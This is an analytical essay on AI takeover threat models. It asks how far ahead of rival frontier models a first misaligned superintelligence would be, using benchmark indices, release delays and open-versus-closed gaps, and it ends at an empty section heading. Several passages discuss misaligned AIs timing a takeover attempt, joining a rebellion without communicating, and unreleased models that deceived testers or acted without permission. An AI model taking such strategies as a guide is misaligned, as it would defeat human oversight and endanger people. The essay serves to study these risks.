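# How far ahead of other frontier models the first misaligned superintelligence would be

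## What it means for one AI to be ahead, and why the distance matters

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the literature on AI risk concerns misaligned superintelligence, and especially the danger of a takeover, in which an AI or group of AIs gains control of the world's future against human wishes.

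Accounts of AI takeover usually follow a single AI, but that AI's developer (the leader) would have competitors (the followers) with AIs of their own. When the leading AI attempted a takeover, some of the followers' AIs might be near-peers, close enough in capability that it could not disregard them. Or they might all be so much weaker that they hardly mattered. The question is which is more likely.

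Writers often assume how far ahead the leading AI would be without arguing for it. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) complained that AI 2027, a widely read scenario of that year, assumes the leading AI rises rapidly to "godlike economic and destructive powers". Others assume that rivals would stay close behind. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) reported often hearing that the leader would always have rivals "only slightly less powerful", and that coalitions of them would hold it in check. Both assumptions reflect a long dispute, chiefly between Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Paul Christiano, about how suddenly AI will advance.

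### What turns on the answer

If a misaligned leader has no near-peers, it faces only humans and weak AIs, and the humans lack the tools that would help them most. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, gives as examples a superintelligent AI to defend against a superintelligent hacker, a second AI to supervise an assistant whose behaviour no human understands, and an AI-run military to counter another. He allows that non-agentic AI, ordinary technology and defences that take fewer resources than attacks could also help constrain such an AI. But he thinks that if development continues unabated, it is likely that at some point only other powerful AI agents could constrain a powerful AI agent.

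If other AIs are nearly as capable as the leader, they could resist it independently, be enlisted by humans, or bargain with either side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that humans should prefer a world with several such AIs. Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, there is roughly a ten per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of superintelligences survives, about a tenth of them are aligned and can advocate for humanity. Humans may also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

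The argument loses force when the population is small. If each of four near-peers has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. That figure assumes the chances are independent, which they probably aren't. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, notes that a flaw in a shared architecture or training method could affect every system built on it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also grant that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

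AIs close behind the leader might take its side. Carlsmith describes misaligned AIs that see a rebellion begin and join it without any prior communication, expecting a share of the gains. So a small gap doesn't guarantee safety, but it does make the outcome depend on the goals of several AIs rather than the leader's alone.

### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, but authors define its start and end differently. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start it with an AI that can do the work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. They end it with superintelligence, which they define as an AI that exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice as much as the best professional exceeds the median one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein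 end it once an AI is autonomously pursuing its goals and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which may happen before it is superintelligent.

People usually expect a fast takeoff to favour a lone leader and a slow one to give others time to catch up. CeSIA describes takeoff this way, and Christiano made a similar point in the discussion under Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He agreed that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

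Decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term from the same 2014 book, means superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough for the project or AI that holds it to "achieve complete world domination". The definition has no fixed threshold. The forum encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology which would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may take much more than being able to destroy it. An AI could therefore lose its decisive strategic advantage without getting weaker, because its rivals had improved.

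Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of advantage. An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without the cooperation of any other AI agent. A set of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over by acting together and are in a position to act together. An AI that is only slightly ahead of others may lack a unilateral advantage but still belong to a group that has a coordination advantage.

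Measuring one AI's lead over others requires a rule for counting AIs, since a developer may run many copies of one model. Carlsmith's rough rule treats instances as a single agent if they work towards the same outcomes in the world and share a lineage. A lineage includes copies, updated versions that keep the same goals, and successors that the AI itself trained to have those goals. AIs from different developers count as different agents even if their goals are similar. Under this rule, a million copies of the leading AI count as one agent, so the distance to estimate is between lineages.

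### Four ways to measure a lead

The simplest measure is time. A time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability, in calendar time.

A capability lead is a difference in ability at one moment, commonly measured in two ways. The first is to subtract one model's score from another's on an index built from many benchmarks. This is convenient, but a point on an index has no natural meaning, and ten points near the top of the scale may represent much more ability than ten near the bottom. The second is to compare how much AI research each side can get done, using Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI R&D progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up a single project's research. If one week of software research with AI help achieves as much as five weeks without it, the multiplier is five. For two developers with equal staff and chips, dividing one multiplier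 by the other gives the ratio of their effective research output.

The fourth measure is an AI's lead in a single decisive field, such as cyber operations, rather than in general ability. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that this may be the measure that matters. To take over, an AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes the matching defences, and where attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge may be enough. His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and only moderately good at logistics and production. But he adds that an AI gains nothing by wrecking civilisation while it still depends on human-run power plants, so it must also be able to rebuild. A reader commenting on one of Kokotajlo's posts similarly distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one in a single important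 capability. Developers who work towards different strengths could each lead in some field, and the leader on a general index could trail in the decisive one.

These measures can diverge widely. In a hypothetical case, two developers follow the same path, with the follower four months behind the leader. Each developer's models gain one index point a month until they score 112, when they become good enough at AI research to raise the pace to ten points a month. Every ten points double a developer's effective research output, but further points also take more research, so the pace then holds steady. The leader reaches 112 in month 12.

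| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Time lead | Gap in points | Ratio of research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 108 | 4 months | 4 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 132 | 110 | 4 months | 22 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 152 | 112 | 4 months | 40 | 16 |
| 20 | 192 | 152 | 4 months | 40 | 16 |

The follower reaches every score exactly four months after the leader, but its deficit in points grows tenfold, and by month 16 the leader can do sixteen times as much research. Measuring the gap only in months would make the race look close throughout.

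In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo argued that a leading project which hoards its discoveries would pull steadily further ahead. In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time, which is the mistake the table illustrates. He compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp one after the other. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. The analogy and the table both assume that the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the same point. A follower that could also draw on the leader's published work would narrow the gap in clock time, and one with too few chips to use the boost would fall further behind.

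It is not settled which measure best predicts whether a takeover would succeed. A reader of the review asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo conceded that his own model was "a bit janky" on this point and guessed that one built on ideas would be better. That seems right for the takeover attempt itself, because the outcome depends on what each side can do at the time, and the date when the weaker side would have caught up matters only if it survives that long. But a lead measured in time is easier to apply to future systems, because "four months behind" still means something when those systems are nothing like today's, while a gap in points on today's benchmarks may not.

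### Which AI counts as the first

The AI that matters for this question is the first one that is both misaligned and capable of takeover. Carlsmith builds his account of the "first critical try" around the capability for takeover. On the standard version of that idea, developers will at some point build an AI that would succeed if it chose to take over, and from then on safety depends on what the AI chooses, no longer on limits to what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in Adler's review. They call the two periods "before" and "after", and in the "before" period the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals.

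The first superintelligence may not be the AI that meets both conditions. It could be aligned, and followed some months later by a second developer's misaligned system. The misaligned AI would then have a negative lead, because it would face a stronger opponent. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* proposes a strategy based on this possibility, which is to ensure that the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, since misaligned ones further back may then be tolerable. The first superintelligence could also be misaligned but unable to take over, because the world had prepared good defences or because near-peers could stop it. In Sotala's scenario, an AI can take over before it is superintelligent in most fields, because it excels in one.

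The ability to take over could emerge gradually. Carlsmith notes that any given attempt succeeds with some probability, so each AI in a succession might be more likely to succeed than the last, with no sharp point at which one gains a decisive strategic advantage. A misaligned AI might try at poor odds if it expected worse odds later, for instance because a rival was catching up.

A useful definition of "capable of takeover" is having a serious chance of success, whether alone or together with other AIs. If the phrase meant capable of taking over alone, the first such AI would be far ahead by definition, since a rival strong enough to stop it would have disqualified it. The looser definition leaves open how strong the other AIs would be, and an estimate should cover attempts that rivals could defeat or join as well as those that no rival could affect.

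### What the answer depends on

An estimate has to start from the gap between today's leading developers and allow for unreleased models, because a system the public has never seen could attempt a takeover, and its strongest rivals could be equally hidden. Whether that gap lasts until takeoff depends on how quickly followers catch up. The speed of takeoff, and above all how steeply research output rises as the AIs improve, determines how large a capability gap a given number of months becomes, as in the table. Whether the lead is enough depends on how large a lead a takeover needs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also measure this in time, by comparing the follower's lag with how long an attack and a defence take to prepare. A four-month lag is enormous if an attack takes a week to prepare, but may matter little if it takes two years.

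## Measured gaps between today's frontier models

Most published estimates of the distance between developers use one of two indices. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into a single score for each model. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses models with results on several of them to estimate how hard each one is, then finds the score that best fits each model's results. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates all the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift old scores by a few points.

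The second index, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, is simpler. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as an average of test scores in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and a general group). The company replaces the tests every few months, and scores from different versions aren't comparable. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in first place in April 2026 with 60 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, also with 60 points, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put its initial lead over the next model at four points. GPT-5.5's score had therefore dropped by at least four points, although the model itself had not changed.

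### Between the leading developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 had by far the longest lead in Epoch AI's data, which start in 2023. It held the highest score for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The jumps from one leader to the next have also become smaller, according to The Decoder's news report on the finding, *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

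The count exaggerates how often the lead changes, because Epoch records a new leader whenever a model scores higher, even if the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani. A few weeks earlier, Epoch had given GPT-5.5 Pro's score an uncertainty range nearly 12 points wide.

Epoch also tracks leads by model rather than by developer, and developers often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI stayed in front for 194 days, until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025. OpenAI retook the lead with o3 about three weeks later and held it for seven months, improving on o3 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. Twice since GPT-4, one developer has led for more than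 half a year, although the seven-week median suggests constant turnover.

How long a model stays on top is still only a rough guide to its time lead, because the next leader may come from the same developer and other developers may be any distance behind. A more direct measure is how long each rival took to match a particular model. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. The table counts a score of 149.8 or more as a match and gives the first matching model from each of four other developers, using the scores Epoch AI listed in late May 2026.

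| Developer | Model | Release date | ECI score | Time after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.9 | 3.6 months |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | 8.0 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 8.0 months |

Google and Anthropic reached the threshold score within a week of each other. Meta took eight months, at least as long as Z.ai, which had published its model's parameters for anyone to use. But Meta's model, Muse Spark, scored five points above the threshold. No model had scored that high until 5 February 2026, so Meta was only about two months behind the frontier when it released Muse Spark. A developer can be very late to one level of ability and much less late to the next, depending on when it releases its models.

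The leading companies' ECI scores were also close in late May, with OpenAI at 159.4, Google at 156.6, Anthropic at 156.2 and Meta at 155.1. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, or one point about every 26 days. At that rate, OpenAI's lead over Meta is about three and a half months.

By mid-July the order had changed. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot at 57, xAI's Grok 4.5 at 54 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 51. The top three models came from three different developers and were within three points of each other, which is about as much as a model can gain from a change in scoring. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that a minor revision of the index in August raised one Meta model by 2.7 points, though it left the top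 of the table unchanged.

The company rebuilt the index in late October 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported that Claude Opus 5.5 came first on three of the nine tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on one. The top two or three developers' released models have been within about four months of each other since 2025, with no settled order among them.

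### Between closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private and controls who can use it, while anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. The gap between closed and open-weight models affects how strong the widely available AIs would be when a leading AI attempted a takeover, including the AIs used by governments and companies with no frontier developer of their own.

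Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. These figures don't match, because a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months at 14 points a year, and more than six at the 15 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since April 2024.

Epoch's method explains most of the difference. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test this, Epoch drew many random resamples of its benchmark data and refitted the index on each one. If the open model scored higher than the leader in at least 5 per cent of the resamples, Epoch treated it as having caught up. This test shortens the measured gap, because an open model that is very probably worse than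 an old leader can still count as its equal. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average gap rose to six months.

A single day shows how much the rule matters. On 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model with a score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. These are the models that had set new highs above that level:

| Release date | New leader | ECI score | Months before 28 May 2026 |
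|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 6.3 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 3.7 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 2.8 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 1.1 |

Kimi K2.6 trailed the leader by 7.8 points. At 14 points a year, that is a gap of about 6.7 months (7.8 ÷ 14 × 12). The table gives almost the same answer, since the frontier first rose above 151.6 with Gemini 3 Pro, 6.3 months earlier. If the resampling could not clearly separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the generous rule would count the two as level. The gap would then be measured only from 5 February, when a better model came out, and would shrink to 3.7 months.

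At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap converts to about seven months, and the difference between that and six months is well within the noise. Epoch's interval for the average gap runs from 7 to 11 points, and 7 points is exactly six months. Six months is a better estimate of how far behind open models were in general ability than four months, which is the shortest lag at which the data can't rule out a tie.

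In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were three months behind the frontier. Its notes give 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch used a tolerance similar to the one in its later four-month estimate, so a model could count as having caught up with a slightly lower score. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. But the October estimate averaged the gap across score levels instead of days. Epoch treated the gap as closed in mid-2024, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was not clearly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the leader. Epoch describes the later figure as slightly larger than October's, but four months is well within October's interval and the method changed, so the two figures are poor evidence that open models are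 falling further behind.

The gap in points varies much more than either average suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied one version of the Artificial Analysis index to models of every date. On 17 June 2026 the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had 51 points and matched a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5, released eight days earlier, was nine points higher. At the end of April, on an earlier version of the index, the best open models had been six points behind the leader. By mid-July Kimi K3 was three points behind, though Moonshot had not yet published its weights. Each new release changes the gap immediately, so a measurement on a single date mostly reflects who released a model last.

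### Between American and Chinese models

Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 comes from the United States. Epoch AI calculated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. For each day, Epoch measured how long it had been since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

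Epoch notes that the gap between Chinese and American models closely resembles the one between open and closed models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Yet over much the same years, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and open models by three. One reason is that the Chinese-American comparison used a one-point tolerance, which is stricter than the significance test used for open and closed models when the uncertainty is several points either way. Another is that Meta's Llama models, which closed the open-weight gap in 2024, counted as open in one comparison and as American in the other.

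Epoch's rule gives a gap of just over six months for the scores of 28 May 2026, because the best Chinese model was again Kimi K2.6, whose score American models had passed with Gemini 3 Pro. So the gap in spring 2026 was close to its historical average.

An average gap of this kind measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which equals the leader's time lead only if the follower keeps pace. A Chinese model reached GPT-4's level after 14 months. By late January 2026, another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had passed OpenAI's o3, scoring 148.2 to o3's 147.3, a little over nine months after o3's release. Catching up with GPT-5 took eight months, as the first table shows. These delays are longer than the average gap because they start on the day a new leader appears, when its lead is greatest. That is also the right starting point if the AI that attempts a takeover is newly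 trained, because its rivals would then be furthest behind.

The gap between American and Chinese models is also sometimes no wider than the gaps among American models. In July 2026 China's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, a point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and further ahead of the best models from xAI and Meta. An American leader's nearest rival outside the top two could well be Chinese.

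### How tests shrink or stretch a gap

Cyber operations are the best measured of the fields that might decide a takeover on their own. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on two kinds of test developed by the institute. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that need a specialist with ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and this held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

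The second kind was the cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber ability.

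AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months from the combined results, narrower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it loses track of a long task. The cyber ranges also have no defenders.

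In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in the same field at six to seven months, at the upper end of AISI's estimate, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. It used a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch built an earlier form of this index from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Epoch also found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

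In cyber operations, a lag of a few months still meant a large difference in ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The model that AISI found closest to GLM-5.2 came out in February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed two months later, and AISI counts them among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing in 2023. Epoch placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce those jumps. If they take longer than usual, the backward-looking gap will grow, but only as the months pass.

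Public test scores can also hide a gap. A model may score well because the test's questions or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination, or because its developer repeatedly tuned it against the test. This can distort the gap between models if some benefit more than others. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively for public tests. It lists this as one reason its four-month figure may be too small. The other is that closed developers do not always release their best models.

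According to IT之家, the October revision of the Artificial Analysis index for the first time puts 60 per cent of its weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open model was three points behind the leader before the change and 12 points behind after it, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it promised for early November. Among models whose weights could be downloaded, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

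Contamination can't account for all of that increase. The revision also gave more weight to long practical tasks in which a model acts on its own, and it spread the scores out. The amount of spreading can be estimated from models' effort settings, which control how long they think before answering, because the range between a model's lowest and highest settings should be about the same on any test. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 that range grew from 20 points to 29 with the revision, and for GPT-6.1 Sol it doubled to 20. If the whole scale stretched by a factor of one and a half to two, the old three-point gap would be about five or six points on the new scale. The other six or seven points would then reflect private questions and harder practical work, though no published data separate the two. This correction is crude, because effort may matter more on the new tasks for reasons unrelated to the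 scale, but it suggests that the gap on public tests was too small by roughly half.

The 26-point gap needs more caution. Globaia notes that the new version re-scored only the newest models, so older open-weight models may lack a score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is also from its developer's lighter and cheaper line. The 12-point gap is the better guide to what open developers could build. The 26-point gap is the better guide to what people could download in late October, counting only models with a score. Neither gap can be converted into months yet, because nobody knows how fast frontier scores rise on the new scale. Artificial Analysis has started a separate Progress Index for comparing models of different ages. Its *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability using item response theory, a statistical method that infers ability and question difficulty together.

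Once the best models answer nearly everything on a test correctly, a better model can't score higher, and followers that reach the same ceiling look like equals. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, about five points a month, and at that rate it would reach 100 per cent in about four more. Any remaining gap would then close, whatever the real difference between the models. Gaps are also hard to measure at the bottom of the scale. yaroslavvb notes that models from 2023 all score so low on today's hard tests that their order is mostly noise. A test measures a gap well only while both models score somewhere in the middle, and models are improving so fast that few tests stay useful for long.

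Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and limits how much it may spend. On the revised index, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, while its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The gain is nearly twice the 12-point gap between it and the best open model, so a comparison at equal cost could give quite a different result from one at full effort. Results on AISI's narrow tasks depended less on how much the models could spend. When AISI raised the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) to 50 million and used its full set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models. AISI thinks its results slightly understate the open models' abilities because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

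Comparing models at equal spending would favour the trailing ones, which are cheaper to run. AISI reports that, at advertised prices, a full range attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker or defender could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts would help where one success in many tries is enough, but much less where the model stalls at the same step every time.

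The choice of task can reverse a gap. The revised index includes FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks from real open-source projects. The projects' maintainers judge whether they would accept the model's changes, and a single serious fault means a score of zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, against 25.7 for Google's new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on its high setting. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, also a coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model with 67 per cent. But it scored 37 per cent on HLE-Diamond, another test in the index, against 68 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34 on a test of scientific work, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra.

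The best single figure for the gap depends on which of these tasks most resembles taking over the world or preventing it. Long, autonomous operations seem a closer match than short questions with one right answer, and limited evidence suggests that followers lag further on them. AISI found a gap of nearly seven months on its ranges and four on its narrow tasks, and the open-weight gap on the Artificial Analysis index grew when the index gave practical work more weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro's win on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is evidence against this pattern. Six or seven months is therefore a more reasonable starting figure than four for the gap between open and closed models.

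## Unreleased models and the true distance between developers

Published estimates of the gap between developers compare release dates, but a takeover could start from a model that only its developer has used. That model's lead would depend on when each developer first reached a given level of ability, whether or not it had released a model that capable.

### Correcting for release delays

A developer's release delay is the time between first having a model of a certain ability and releasing it. Suppose the leader has such a model on day 0, and the follower has an equally able one T days later. The gap between their releases is T plus the follower's delay minus the leader's delay. Rearranging gives T, the true time lead:

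true time lead = release gap + (leader's delay − follower's delay)

The table applies this to a follower whose release comes four months after the leader's.

| Case | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | True time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal delays | 2 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Secretive leader | 5 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| Secretive follower | 1 month | 4 months | 1 month |

Equal release delays cancel out, however long they are. If the secretive follower had held its model for six months, the true lead would be minus one month, meaning the apparent follower had its model first.

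Something like this may have happened in 2025. According to Epoch AI's model table, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and took first place on the ECI from OpenAI's o1. By release date, Google was therefore 22 days ahead of OpenAI in beating o1. But OpenAI was first unless Google already had Gemini 2.5 Pro by 20 December, 95 days before releasing it. If OpenAI was first, it led continuously from September 2024 to November 2025, and Google's three weeks in front came from release timing. The comparison assumes that OpenAI didn't improve o3 much between December and April.

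### How long developers held models back in 2026

Developers rarely say when they first had a model, but Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage internal systems. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it generally, because its ability to find and exploit software flaws would also help attackers. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Some had already been using the model for several weeks (*Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the period of purely internal use was shorter than six weeks. On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, 15 weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview, it released Claude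 Fable 5, the first model of this class that anyone could use.

The 15-week delay is an approximate figure for general ability, because Fable 5 was a new model and the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the final one. For cyber operations, the delay has not yet ended. Anthropic released the new model as Fable 5, which blocks high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology, and as Mythos 5, which lifts those blocks for a few trusted partners. It did the same with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A rival could match everything the public can do with Fable and still be well behind Anthropic in cyber operations, the field that might matter most. Governments can also change who has access. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that US government directives led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos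 models.

OpenAI has not given a date for its first internal use of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that evaluation results from the previous few days were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The rollout began on 3 September, at first to a limited group, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI therefore had the model for at least 27 days before releasing it. The gap was probably longer, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions that some of Astra's training was paused after an incident in July, so a version of the model existed by about then. OpenAI had also used an internal version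 to solve or make substantial progress on ten open mathematical problems, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

OpenAI already had a better model when it released GPT‑6 Astra to customers. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it announced a solution to a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. It used an internal model that it called "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" and had been training since 28 August. About 10,000 copies of an agent built on this model found the proof on 5 September. The first agents had started 88 hours earlier, so they were already working on the day Astra launched. OpenAI also used the model for the mathematics manuscripts it published in October, when the model was still unreleased.

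OpenAI has not quantified "significantly more capable", so the new model's lead over Astra in index points is unknown. The new model may be a later version of Astra. OpenAI says the new model's training began on 28 August, the same day it restarted a large training run for future Astra versions, but it has not said that they are the same run.

Some models are never released to the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did things it didn't have permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, so staff might still be using GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI hasn't said when it first had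 the model or how capable it is. A different model, still in training, got onto the internet on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models that month, and three if the Navier–Stokes model was neither of these.

Rivals hold models back too. Epoch AI's table lists AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, as unreleased, with a date of May 2026 and no ECI score. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions mathematical advances from Anthropic and Google. Even open-weight developers delay releases, as Moonshot did with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

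The two measurable release delays are about 15 weeks for Mythos-class models and at least four weeks for Astra, a difference of up to 11 weeks, or two and a half months. If delays at leading developers usually differ by no more than that, a four-month release gap could mean a true lead of one and a half to six and a half months. Without start dates from Google, xAI or Meta, there is no reason to expect correcting for delays to lengthen a lead more often than shorten it. The correction probably does lengthen the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Adding delays of one to three and a half months to a release gap of six or seven months gives a lead of seven to ten and a half months, minus however long open-weight developers hold their own models before release. Secrecy may also lengthen a lead by slowing rivals, because they cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot query.

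Developers themselves can misjudge these distances. OpenAI began its mathematics effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It later traced the rumours to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. When OpenAI finished, it still believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes and offered them a joint announcement. The pair had actually solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. An AI considering a takeover might be just as unsure of what its rivals have.

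### What a pause does to a lead

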